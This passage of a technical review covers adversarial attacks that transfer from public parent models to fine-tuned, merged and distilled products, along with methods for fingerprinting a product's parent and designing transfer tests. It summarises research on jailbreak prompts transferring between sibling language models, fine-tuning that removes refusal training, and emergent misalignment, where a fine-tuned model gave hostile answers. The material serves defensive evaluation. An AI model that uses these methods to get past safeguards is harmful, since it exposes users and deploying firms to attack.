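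The clearest result comes from experiments on two sets of handwritten digits, with a perturbation budget equivalent to about 16/255. An independently trained victim kept more than 80% accuracy on the attacked images, a victim that shared a parent with the surrogate kept 70.59%, and a victim fine-tuned from the surrogate itself kept 17.53%. The last two figures do not cleanly compare an attack from a sibling with one from a parent, because the siblings' shared parent was trained on photographs of house numbers and the direct parent on handwritten digits. Task similarity also affected transfer in its own right. Of two parents adapted to the same digit task with equal amounts of data, the one whose digits looked more like the child's produced attacks that transferred better.

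The authors also defined a measure of transfer that allows for differences in the victims' general robustness:

$$\gamma = \frac{a_b - a_w}{a_w}$$

Here $a_w$ is the victim's accuracy under a white-box attack and $a_b$ is its accuracy under the transferred one. If these are 50% and 60%, γ is 0.2. A value near zero means the transferred attack works almost as well as the white-box one. For the fine-tuned digit model, γ was negative, so the attack computed on the parent did more damage than the same one-step attack computed on the child. In most comparisons γ was lower for related models than for independent ones, but on one task it was higher for the siblings than for the independent pair.

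Both studies are now mainly of historical interest for estimating risk. The networks in the 2020 study were small, and its attack needed a surrogate with the same labels as the victim. The 2018 study suggested that full fine-tuning protects strongly, which hasn't held up for untargeted attacks. *Downstream Transfer Attack* reports an average success rate above 90% across three pretraining methods, three kinds of fine-tuning and ten data sets, with a budget of 10/255. That attack is untargeted, so the comparable figure for the flower model is the untargeted 37.25%, not 1.1%.

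Wang and colleagues' attacker could find the best layer to attack by sending a few trial images to the victim. The newer attack improves on this partly by choosing the layer using only the parent, based on how far each layer's features can be pushed from their clean values. The weakest layers depended on how the developer had pretrained the encoder. They were layers 1 to 3 in one vision transformer, 7 to 9 in another and 11 to 12 in a third.

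More fine-tuning should move a child model further from its parent, but we don't know how much, if any, would stop attacks from transferring. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) used four public base models to attack speech recognisers privately fine-tuned from them, in three languages. They never queried the victim, and they added only quiet noise, with a signal-to-noise limit of 27 decibels, or about 500 to 1 in power. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. This rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, so it can exceed 100%. The researchers report that attacks still transferred after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. They tried only to spoil transcripts, which is easier than making the victim produce a chosen sentence.

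### Merged models

Merging combines the weights of several models built on the same parent into a single model that can do all their tasks, without further access to their training data. Earlier work had found that merging can neutralise backdoors, so it seemed to offer protection without extra effort. *Merge Now, Regret Later* (Gangwal and Sharma, 2025) tested whether merging also protects against transfer attacks.

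They fine-tuned a public CLIP image model for each of seven tasks, including recognising cars, traffic signs and satellite scenes. They then merged the fine-tuned models by four methods, each with and without a later correction step, which gave eight merged models. The attacker held either the public parent or the model fine-tuned for the task under attack. Holding the fine-tuned model is realistic when a firm merges models it found online. An attacker could upload a useful model, keep a copy as the surrogate and wait for a firm to merge it. With five gradient attacks and one query-based attack, they tested 336 settings in total.

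Gangwal and Sharma's headline figure is a relative transfer rate above 95%, which is the success rate on the merged models divided by the success rate on the surrogate. This ratio can mislead. On a texture task, for example, attacks made on the parent fooled the parent only 32.66% of the time and the merged models about 63% of the time, which gives a relative rate of 194%. In the main table, nine of the 14 pairings of task and surrogate exceed 95%, though Gangwal and Sharma give the number as ten in the text.

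Plain success rates give a clearer picture. Averaging the figures in their tables for the strongest attack, over all seven tasks and eight merged models, gives:

| Surrogate | Average success on merged models |
|---|---|
| The public parent | 67% |
| The fine-tuned component for the task | 95% |
| A different CLIP model, not fine-tuned | 40% |
| The different CLIP model, fine-tuned for the task | 59% |

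The matched surrogates beat the unmatched ones by 27 and 36 percentage points. Architecture may explain some of that gap, because the unmatched model was a ResNet-50 and the victims were vision transformers. The perturbation budget was also large, at 16/255 for most tasks, and an attack counted as successful if it changed the victim's answer at all, even if the original answer was wrong.

Merging did not protect these models, and against an attacker with the parent it made matters worse. The same attacks fooled the separate fine-tuned children about 50% of the time, compared with 67% for the merged models and 76% for those made by simple averaging. The arithmetic of averaging suggests why. If $\theta_0$ is the parent's weights and $\tau_t$ is the change that fine-tuning made for task t, the average of T children is

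$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_t.$$

If the seven changes are equally large and at right angles to one another, averaging the children produces a model only $1/\sqrt{7}$, or about 0.38, times as far from the parent as each child is.

Gangwal and Sharma offer a related explanation. They propose that the averaged model's gradient lies near the centre of its components' gradients, so it is fairly well aligned with any of them. The average cosine similarity between the surrogate's and victim's gradients was 0.083 for simple averaging and 0.009 for the other methods.

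The correction step, called representation surgery, makes the merged model's features more like those of the fine-tuned child for each task. It made attacks crafted on the parent less successful, but generally made those crafted on the child more successful when the attacker used stronger methods. A firm that merges public components can therefore make the parent less useful to attackers as a surrogate while making the child more useful.

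Targeted attacks made on the parent had a relative rate of 0.14%, compared with 80.55% for those made on the fine-tuned component. Attacks from the parent also failed almost completely against the unmerged children, so merging was probably not the reason they failed, although the paper credits it.

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the parent model for merged language models. One adversarial text, optimised against a range of possible merges, transferred well among merged models with the same parent but much less well to those with a different parent. An attacker may therefore not need to know the exact proportions a firm used in its merge.

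### Distilled models

In distillation, a firm trains a new model to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. A new model that starts from random weights is not a child in the sense used here, and the attacker has none of its weights. But compressed models often start with some of the existing model's layers, so they also share those weights.

Training a distilled model from fresh weights rules out attacks that depend on shared internal coordinates, but not attacks on the input. Papernot and colleagues trained a surrogate this way to imitate Amazon and Google classifiers, and inputs crafted against the surrogate also fooled the classifiers. Those classifiers handled simple digits, so the result can't be used to estimate how often attacks would transfer between a modern distilled model and its parent.

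Shared data may also allow attacks to transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared pretraining was strongly associated with transfer, and suggested that models with different designs can also become similar through common data sources. A firm that distils a model to avoid attacks that transfer from its parent should therefore test the result as it would test a model built directly on the parent.

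### Siblings from a fine-tuning service

Many firms upload examples to a provider, which fine-tunes one of its own models on them and hosts the result. If the service is open to the public, an attacker can buy a model fine-tuned from the same parent as the victim's. The provider often sets the training method for all its customers, so the two models may differ only in their fine-tuning data, and the attacker can choose data from the victim's field.

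How much this helps the attacker depends on what they get back. If the base model is open, the attacker can already download it and compute gradients on it, so the service mainly adds a copy of the provider's training method. If the base is closed, the attacker may get only query access to the sibling, not its weights. They can still test inputs on it without the victim seeing the attempts, though the provider can see them. In 2018, Wang and colleagues anticipated a more serious version, in which the attacker poses as a customer to obtain a proprietary parent model.

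Tan and colleagues tested transfer between siblings directly. They took five children of Llama 2 7B Chat, fine-tuned on general instructions, programming or school mathematics, and used prompts made on one child against the others. Success was moderate but consistent across all the target models. Their method uses the internal features of the model on which the prompts are made, so the result applies to an attacker who can download a sibling, but not necessarily to one who can only query it.

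### Weakened safety training

Fine-tuning can also make a chatbot less safe without any transfer attack, because further training can partly undo the training that taught it to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety behaviour by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 on OpenAI's own service (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data sets also weakened refusals, though less.

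More recent evidence shows that fine-tuning can cause damage in areas unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave almost none. The fine-tuned model still refused most direct requests for harmful help, so a test of refusals alone would have missed most of the change.

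When fine-tuning weakens a child model's refusals, a user may get a forbidden answer simply by asking. This is separate from transfer because it requires no surrogate, but it also makes transfer attacks more effective, since a prompt that almost overcame the parent's refusals may succeed against the child. The child can then be easier to attack than its parent, even though its weights have moved away from the parent's.

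The two effects are easy to confuse in a test. Suppose a child answers 15% of harmful requests when asked plainly and 40% when the requests carry an attack made on the parent. The attack accounts for only 25 of those 40 percentage points. Qi and colleagues used the same Llama 2 chat model as Tan and colleagues, and two of the same instruction data sets, so weakened refusals could explain part of the success of attacks between siblings. The distinction also affects what a firm should do, because keeping the parent's identity secret would not reduce the 15%.

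## What outsiders can learn about the parent, and what it is worth to them

### Documentation, licences and leaks

Outsiders can often look up the parent, because the firm has published its name. Developers who upload a child model to a public repository such as Hugging Face usually name the parent on the model card, a page that describes the model and its uses.

Some licences require developers to name the parent model. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who offers a product that uses the model to display "Built with Llama" prominently, and anyone who distributes a model made from it to begin that model's name with "Llama". The licence for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a modified MIT licence with a narrower rule. According to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, a commercial product must display the name "Kimi K2.5" only once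 it passes 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the revenue threshold as a monthly figure. Products below both thresholds don't have to name the parent.

Regulators may receive the same information without the public seeing it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation that covers any third-party pre-trained systems they used and how they modified them. Providers prepare this documentation for the authorities, so outsiders learn nothing from it unless it leaks.

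A product's own network traffic can also reveal the parent. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without naming its parent. Within hours, a developer routed the tool's traffic through a proxy server on his own machine and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. The previous version had blocked such interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again, but by then the identifier was public. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the parent after users pressed it.

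BestHub also reports that Moonshot staff tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and found it identical to Kimi's. This is weaker evidence than the identifier, because a firm can use another model's tokenizer with its own weights. Cursor's later *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and describes further pretraining, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning.

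A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. We can't predict from this how well attacks made on Kimi K2.5 would work on Composer 2, because the earlier results suggest that transfer depends on how far the weights moved, and computation is a poor measure of that.

### Fingerprinting an image encoder

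If a firm has kept its parent out of documents and traffic, an outsider can still test the product itself. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, did this for image classifiers by using the fact that two pictures with the same features under a frozen encoder get the same label from every head. An outsider can make such a pair on a candidate parent, send both pictures to the victim and see whether the labels agree. The procedure has five steps:

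1. Collect the candidate parents and some ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues used seven candidates and photographs from a public data set unrelated to the victims' tasks.
2. For each photograph x and each candidate encoder h, start from a plain grey image and adjust it by gradient descent until its features are close to those of x. The result x′ approximately minimises ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖. The researchers ran 30,000 steps and set no perturbation budget, so x′ can look like abstract noise.
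3. Round x′ to whole pixel values, and discard the pair if the candidate itself now gives x and x′ different labels.
4. Send both pictures to the victim and record only the top label for each.
5. For each candidate, calculate the share of pairs whose labels match. The candidate with the highest share is the presumed parent, unless that share falls below a threshold, in which case the answer is "none of these".

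For a victim with c classes, the threshold was the larger of 0.3 and 1.5/c. The pairs depend only on the candidate parents, so an outsider can make them once and use them on any number of victims. A fingerprint that Wang and colleagues had proposed in 2018 needed the victim's confidence scores.

Chen and colleagues tested 126 victim models with frozen encoders, combining seven parent models, six tasks and three head designs. Random guessing would identify the right parent one time in seven (14.3%).

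| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Parents correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 39.7% |
| 5 | 70 | 84.1% |
| 10 | 140 | 95.2% |
| 20 | 280 | 97.6% |
| 50 | 700 | 100% |

The method was less reliable when the true parent was missing from the list. It wrongly named a parent for 5 of 18 victims built on an eighth encoder, and for 5 of 36 trained from scratch.

Products with few possible answers are also harder to fingerprint, because labels often match by chance. On classifiers that told dogs from cats, pairs made on the encoder VGG19 matched 66% to 86% of the time, even though the true parent was its close relative VGG16. With 100 classes, the same wrong encoder matched 4% to 13% of the time. A stricter test reduces the risk of chance matches by ignoring the most common label among the matches and requiring at least seven matches on other labels. Seven is log₂(1/0.01) rounded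 up, enough to rule out random labeling at the 1% significance level. With ten pairs per candidate, only 32 of the 126 identifications passed, and all 32 were correct. With 100 pairs, all 126 passed.

Identification also generally became less accurate as the firm fine-tuned more of the encoder's layers, especially in encoders with batch normalisation, which rescales features using running averages that shift with the new training data. When the firm had discarded the encoder's last two blocks of layers and the attacker didn't know this, the method identified 83 of 126 parents. It also struggled to tell closely related models apart, so a fingerprint may identify a model closely related to the parent instead of the parent itself. In a test with clean parents and backdoored versions fine-tuned from them, the method found the correct parent for 15 of the 27 models built on clean parents and 19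 of the 27 built on backdoored ones.

A firm can make its parent model harder to identify. When Chen and colleagues randomly cropped each incoming image to 85% of its area and resized it, correct identifications fell from 21 of 21 to 13, but the classifiers' average accuracy also fell, from 77.5% to 72.3%. Retraining every layer to make its features less similar to those of the parent reduced correct identifications to 7 of 21, compared with 3 expected from guessing, and accuracy was 79.1%. Retraining works by removing the similarity in features that feature-level transfer attacks also exploit.

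### Tracing the lineage of language models

Anyone who holds the weights of both models can compare them directly. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) classifies methods as white-box if they use parameters, activations or internal representations. One such method could use the cosine similarity that separated related from unrelated models in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. White-box methods suit a model repository, an auditor, or a customer who has received the model's files, but an outsider can't use them on a hosted product.

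Developers can also prepare evidence of lineage in advance. They can embed a watermark in the parent, but this works only for parents marked before their release. They can also provide an attestation, a signed record linking the child's weights file to the parent's, usually using cryptographic hashes. A customer can then check that the file they hold is the one in the record. The signature shows who vouches for the lineage, but the customer still has to trust that the developer described the training truthfully.

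Tests that need only outputs are open to outsiders as well. In Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, the tester sends T short random prompts to a candidate parent f and a suspected child g, and compares the first token of each answer. Their similarity is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\big],$$

where the term in brackets counts 1 if both models produce the same token for prompt $x_j$ and 0 otherwise. The prompts avoid famous phrases and other text that almost any model would complete in the same way.

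No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models that learned from similar text also agree fairly often. The tester measures how often g agrees with each of a set of *control models*, which should not be ancestors of g, and uses a statistical test to check whether f agrees with g significantly more often than each control does. f passes only if it beats every control, with a correction that keeps the chance of a false result from sampling to at most 5%. If there are several candidates, the tester takes the one most similar to g and compares it with all the others and the controls.

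Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of the parent-child links they reported were real (precision), and they found 80 to 90% of the real links (recall). Selecting the most informative prompts gave similar results with 500. On the benchmark of smaller models, raising the number of unselected prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased recall from 56% to 77% but reduced precision from 95% to 92%, because the test began to detect similarities between models with no shared lineage. The test also needs suitable controls, since precision on that benchmark was below 10% with only four chosen at random.

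Zhang and colleagues found that this test can fail on products that put their own formatting around a user's message. They measured performance by the chance that a related pair of models scores higher than an unrelated pair (the AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5). When every model received plain prompts, the AUC was 0.988. When each model received prompts in its usual format, so that a parent given plain text might be compared with a child given chat-formatted prompts, it fell to 0.556, or 0.722 if the candidate parents were also chat models. An outsider rarely controls how a hosted product formats its prompts, so the lower figures are closer to what they would get.

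Zhang and colleagues' method, Stemma, tests for shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions. The tester selects 40 questions that the candidate parent gets wrong by a clear margin, whatever the order of the options, and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. The tester then asks the suspected child each question with the options in four different orders, which takes 160 queries per candidate parent. With the base model Qwen-2.5-7B as the candidate, its instruction-tuned child matched 39 of the 40 answers, while an unrelated model from the same company matched 10. Choosing the questions requires the parent's token probabilities, which anyone can compute if its weights are public.

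Stemma reached an AUC of 0.967 on 770 pairs of models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. It detected 87.8% of related pairs with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated ones. In a second test, with system prompts, retrieved documents and other common changes to deployment, it detected 93.5%. Zhang and colleagues counted two models as related if they belonged to the same family, so a match doesn't necessarily identify the direct parent. An outsider who checks a product against 100 unrelated candidates should expect about one false match at the 1% threshold. None of the firms in these tests tried to evade detection, and both teams acknowledge that a firm that did might succeed.

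### What the parent's identity adds to an attack

Arakelyan and colleagues studied which facts about a victim help an attacker who already has its parent. They adapted 21 public image encoders to four data sets, two of general photographs, one of pets and one of flowers. They gave each child a new head of one or three layers, and trained either that head alone or all the weights. That gives 16 children per encoder, or 336 across the 21 encoders. A second set of 16 from one encoder, used in a separate test, would account for the study's total of 352 models.

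Each model served in turn as the victim, with the other models built on the same encoder as surrogates. The study reports about 20,000 comparisons, counting different types of attack on the same pair of models separately. For each surrogate that differed from the victim, the researchers compared the success of the transferred attack with that of a white-box attack on the victim. A mismatch in tuning mode (all weights or only the head) reduced the transferred attack's success most, followed by a mismatch in training data set. A mismatch in the number of layers in the head mattered least.

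The ranking applies mainly to victims with frozen encoders. Surrogate attacks worked nearly as well as white-box attacks on these victims, but were much weaker against fully tuned ones, where knowing more about the training made almost no difference. The victim's uncertainty under attack also depended more on the firm's choices than on the attacker's. It varied strongly with the victim's tuning mode and data set, but hardly at all with the surrogate's tuning mode.

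An attacker who doesn't know these details can attack without a surrogate child. Arakelyan and colleagues' *backbone attack*, the feature-level form of PGD introduced earlier, uses only the public encoder. It did better than almost all the surrogate attacks and was nearly as successful as white-box attacks. The researchers report that it worked regardless of the victim's tuning mode, data set or head. Withholding those details therefore seems to offer little protection once an attacker knows the parent.

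The researchers go further and argue that having the parent's weights is at least as useful as knowing everything about the victim except its weights. To test this, they trained two sets of models with matching recipes but different batch sizes, and used one set to attack the other. On average, the backbone attack did as well as this attack or better. But they report that both sets started from the same public encoder, so the attacker who knew the recipe also had the parent. The test supports the narrower conclusion that knowing the recipe adds little if the attacker already has the parent.

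The study doesn't measure how much an attacker loses by not knowing the parent, because all its surrogates were matched to the target's parent. The only attacker without the parent used Square, a method that tries random changes and keeps those that help. It was allowed ten queries per image, at most a hundredth of what such attacks usually need, so the comparison gives little support to the researchers' claim to beat a strong black-box attack.

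The success rates are also hard to interpret because they include images that the victim would have misclassified without any attack. For one network design adapted to the same ten-class task, the average transfer rate ranged from 48% to 90%, depending on how the developer had pretrained the encoder. Some parents may be much more dangerous to build on than others, but part of that range could arise because some encoders produced less accurate classifiers.

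### Whether secrecy protects a deployment

A firm that hides its parent model assumes that attacks transfer better from a surrogate with the same parent, that outsiders can't identify the parent, and that trying every likely parent would take them too much effort.

The assumption that attacks work better with a matched surrogate has reasonable support. In Gangwal and Sharma's tests, attacks succeeded 67% of the time with the true parent as the surrogate and 40% of the time with an unmatched model of a different architecture. Merged language models showed a similar pattern, but some image attacks succeed without the exact parent.

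We can use such rates to estimate what disclosure gives an attacker. Let m and u be the success rates with a matched and an unmatched surrogate, and let p be the chance that the attacker's best guess at the parent is right. Without disclosure, a single attempt succeeds with probability pm + (1 − p)u. With disclosure, it succeeds with probability m, so the gain is

$$(1-p)(m-u).$$

With the rates above, if an attacker has a 30% chance of guessing the parent correctly, disclosing it adds about 19 percentage points to the attack's success rate. If the attacker can fingerprint the victim and identify the parent 95% of the time, disclosure adds only about 1.4 points. The rates come from different systems, so these figures are not a forecast, but they illustrate how quickly secrecy loses its value as the attacker's guess improves.

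Most of the evidence suggests that outsiders can identify a parent model. Cursor's stayed hidden for only hours, and both fingerprinting methods need only a few hundred queries in favourable conditions. Keeping the parent secret still forces an attacker to interact with the product before attacking it, which gives the provider something to log. The parent is also harder to identify if the product gives few distinct answers or if its features have moved far from the parent's. In the second case, however, attacks made on the parent are also likely to transfer less well, so the firm has less need for secrecy. Secrecy is both needed and dependable for a content filter that runs on a frozen encoder and blocks images silently, because the encoder is still fully exposed but the attacker sees no labels to compare.

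The effort needed to try every likely parent depends on how many there are. For image encoders, a careful attacker can often prepare inputs for many candidates on a single graphics card. For large language models, the choice of parents can be narrow. VentureBeat mentions only six other families of open models that Cursor could have used instead of Kimi, from Meta, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Nvidia. Nikolić and colleagues assembled a benchmark of smaller models from popular downloads, with 57 pre-trained models and 383 derived ones. These figures don't measure market share, and one family can contain many sizes and versions, but they suggest that an attacker could cover a large part of the field with a fairly short list.

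Suppose there is an 80% chance that the parent is among the five most likely candidates, and the attacker submits one input made on each. At the same rates, the chance that at least one input succeeds is about 62% or more (0.8 × 67% + 0.2 × 40%). An attacker who knew the parent would have a 67% chance with a single input. In this example, keeping the parent secret makes the attacker submit four more inputs and lowers the chance of success by at most about five percentage points.

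Computation is a greater obstacle with the largest models. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, so its weights alone take up about a terabyte at 8 bits each, and a gradient-based attack needs more memory than that. Trying several parents of this size would be expensive, but an attacker who could afford only one could still use fingerprinting to choose it. If the fingerprinting method needs no token probabilities, the attacker can run it on outputs from a hosting company without holding the weights.

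### Who else needs to know the parent

Customers, auditors and the firm's own engineers also need to know the parent. Customers who don't know the parent can't test whether attacks made on it work against the product, but an attacker who has fingerprinted the product can. VentureBeat points to customers' questions about compliance, supply chains and whether a vendor has met its base model's licence terms. If the licence requires attribution, keeping the parent secret may breach it.

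The need to identify a model's parent is most urgent when someone finds a flaw in a widely used parent. Nikolić and colleagues describe an organisation that must then find all the flawed model's descendants among the models it uses, and withdraw, retrain or strengthen each one. Their test could help if no records exist, but at 80 to 90% recall it would miss five to ten of 50 affected models. False matches would lead the organisation to retrain models that never had the flaw. Accurate lineage records would avoid both errors, and Zhang and colleagues also advise against relying on fingerprint scores alone to attribute a model.

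A firm can disclose its model's lineage to customers and auditors under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing it, if the licence allows this. It can also remove model identifiers from its network traffic and error messages, which takes little work. But the lineage gets harder to keep secret as more customers learn it, and the firm can't make the parent's name secret again once it is public. A firm that keeps the lineage confidential should still test its product assuming that the attacker has the right parent model.

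## How to design a transfer test for a deployment

A transfer test measures how often inputs made on other models fool the deployed one. The firm that built the product is well placed to run it, because it knows the parent and can compare the result with a direct attack on its own weights. That access can also spoil the test. An engineer who checks each attempt against the victim is doing something an outsider with no access couldn't do. The steps are:

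1. Write down what the attacker knows and can submit.
2. Choose the surrogates.
3. Decide which wrong answers count as harm, and whether the attack is untargeted or targeted.
4. Fix the perturbation budget.
5. Make the altered inputs on the surrogates only, and save them.
6. Send the saved inputs to the victim once.
7. Compare the results with the controls.

### The attacker's knowledge

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a checklist for testing defences, tells testers to begin with the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It says a firm may assume that information stays secret only if the firm could easily replace it after a leak and nobody could extract it by querying the system. The parent model's identity meets neither condition, because fingerprinting can reveal it and the firm can't change it without rebuilding the product. The attacker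 in the test should therefore have the parent model but not the fine-tuned weights, and usually not the private training data.

### Choosing the surrogates

A reasonable set of models contains the parent, a child that the team tunes from it on public data, several siblings and at least one unmatched model. The parent alone is enough for a feature-level attack. The child gives the attacker a label loss to optimize, and comparing the siblings shows how much the result depends on tuning method, data and random seed. The team should not train any of these models on the victim's private data, because an outside attacker doesn't have it.

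The unmatched surrogate should be similar to the victim in architecture, size, accuracy and training to resist attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks could transfer poorly between two models of the same architecture if only one had been trained to resist attacks, and better between robust models with different architectures. If the unmatched surrogate and the victim differ in this training, the comparison will partly measure the effect of the training instead of shared lineage.

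A single surrogate can be unusually good or bad by chance. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights and used them to attack the same 100 image classifiers. They made pairs of altered images, one on each surrogate, with identical attack settings. Among images that fooled at least one classifier, the two images in a pair had the same result only 27% of the time. The figure fell to 14% when success also required the classifier to give the same wrong label as the surrogate. None of these models had a pretrained parent. Surrogates that share one may agree more often, but the team can only find out by using several.

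Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing with at least three surrogates, including one very similar to the victim and one dissimilar, and say that five or more would be better. They did not test this proposal. They measure similarity by CKA and suggest thresholds of about 0.55 for "similar" and 0.35 for "dissimilar". Those thresholds come from convolutional image networks and would not work for the language models that Gupta and colleagues compared, where even independent models sometimes scored 0.99. Cox and Bunzel also argue that no organisation could test every possible attack from every possible surrogate, so any test covers only a sample.

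Earlier research on choosing surrogates mostly dealt with attackers who lacked access to the victim's parent model. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020), Miller and Vosoughi stopped training their surrogates early. On small images, attacks from an undertrained surrogate cut five victims' accuracy to between 2% and 6%, compared with 16% to 27% for the fully trained version. The gains were smaller on larger images and sometimes disappeared. The best stopping point was nearly always the same for every victim, so an attacker could find it using other models, without querying the victim.

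*How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) compared 48 image classifiers using a score based on how large a change to the image each attack needed. A transfer attack scored 1 if it needed no larger a change than a white-box attack, and 0 if it did no better than an attack using 2,000 queries. With one common transfer method, a randomly chosen surrogate averaged −0.16, while the best surrogate for each image averaged 0.52. Choosing surrogates by how well their attacks worked on other available models gave 0.38, and adding 200 queries to the victim raised this only to 0.40. A team can therefore choose good surrogates by first testing their attacks on other models. The averages exclude surrogates with architectures similar to the victim's, so they are weak evidence of how those would perform.

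It is less clear whether the team should look for surrogates that are themselves hard to attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying one, but *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no significant link between a surrogate's robustness and how well attacks transfer from it. It ranked 68 defended image classifiers by robustness, used one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate, and found correlations between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. Ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate link, so it is sensible to include one robust surrogate but not to rely on it.

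### Harm, budget and attack method

The test should measure the harm that matters to the firm. For the office door, the firm may care most about targeted attacks that let a stranger in. For an image filter, the harm is a banned picture that passes as allowed, and the opposite error may hardly matter. For a chatbot, it is an answer the model should have refused to give.

Many image studies use a budget of 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues object that a change this large can damage a picture enough to confuse many models, even if the models share no weakness. They mainly use 4/255 for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks they keep 16/255, because damage alone rarely produces one chosen label and most attacks had a success rate near zero at 4/255.

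A firm also has to consider who will see the picture. If nobody looks at uploads to a filter, the attacker can make changes that a person would easily notice. Testing at perturbation budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 shows how quickly the risk grows. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the budget, because success should never fall as the budget rises.

The attack method can matter as much as the surrogate. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and ran many under the same conditions. A basic iterative attack, almost the same as PGD, fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images but a vision transformer on only 7.5%. A later method, GRA, fooled the surrogate slightly less often (97.5%) but the transformer far more often (46.3%). Success on the surrogate therefore poorly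 predicts which method will transfer. The team should try several methods, choose between them by testing on a stand-in sibling, and give each surrogate the same number of attack steps.

### Making the inputs and running the test

The central rule for this stage, from Awad and colleagues, is that the attacker sends no queries to the target while generating the attack. The team can adjust the method freely on the stand-in sibling, but it must finish before it queries the target. It should save altered images as ordinary files with whole-number pixel values, because fractional changes may disappear when someone uploads the image.

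The victim should be the complete product, including the wrapper around the model. Saved images should go through the normal upload, and prompts through the normal chat interface. Running the same inputs on the bare model shows how much protection the surrounding system adds. If the product can answer the same input differently each time, the team should decide in advance how many times to submit each input, because an input that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

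### Controls

The first control is to use only inputs that the victim handles correctly when clean. Otherwise the test counts ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues keep only inputs that every system in the comparison gets right, which is fair but may favour easy inputs. For a chatbot, the equivalent is a set of harmful requests that it refuses when asked plainly. The team should also report accuracy on all the clean inputs, since it can't be measured from the filtered set.

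The test inputs should differ from one another. Katzir and Elovici made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits and found that versions of the same image transferred at similar rates, while rates varied widely between images. A total of 500 altered versions made from 20 photographs therefore gives much less information about transfer than one altered version of each of 500 photographs.

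*Random changes of equal size* show how much harm the distortion does by itself. At a budget of 8/255, the team can move each colour value up or down by 8 at random. For text, it can insert as many random tokens as the attack adds, in the same place. One random change per input is a fair comparison with one attack per input. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying at least 10,000 random changes on each example, but as a check on the white-box attack, which needs improving if random search finds errors it missed.

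The *unmatched surrogate* gives the baseline for measuring what shared lineage may add.

A *white-box attack on the victim* gives a worst-case reference. An attacker with the victim's weights can do anything a transfer attacker can, so a perfect white-box attack would never do worse. If the transfer attack fools the victim more often, the team's white-box attack was too weak to serve as a ceiling. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking whether twice as many steps or several random starting points improve it. They also recommend comparing attacks input by input, because an average can hide cases where only the supposedly weaker attack succeeded. The worst-case count should include every input on which any attack in the test fools the victim. That count is still a lower bound, because a better attack might find more.

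### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a team tests an image classifier on 500 photographs that the classifier labels correctly when they are clean. The matched surrogate is a child that the team tuned from the classifier's parent, and the unmatched one is a similar model with a different parent. The team runs the same untargeted attack on both surrogates, with a budget of 8/255. Attacks from the matched surrogate fool the classifier on 310 photographs, attacks from the unmatched one on 120, and random changes on 15.

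The two attacks both succeed on 100 photographs, which gives this breakdown:

| | Unmatched attack succeeds | Unmatched attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched attack succeeds** | 100 | 210 |
| **Matched attack fails** | 20 | 170 |

The success rates are 62% and 24%, so the gain from matching is 38 percentage points. Only the photographs on which the attacks had different results affect the gain. With b = 210, c = 20 and n = 500,

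$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{190}{500} = 0.38.$$

The standard error for paired results is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{230-72.2}}{500} \approx 0.025.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 5 points, or 33 to 43. Treating the two sets of results as independent would ignore that both attacks used the same photographs, and would give nearly plus or minus 6.

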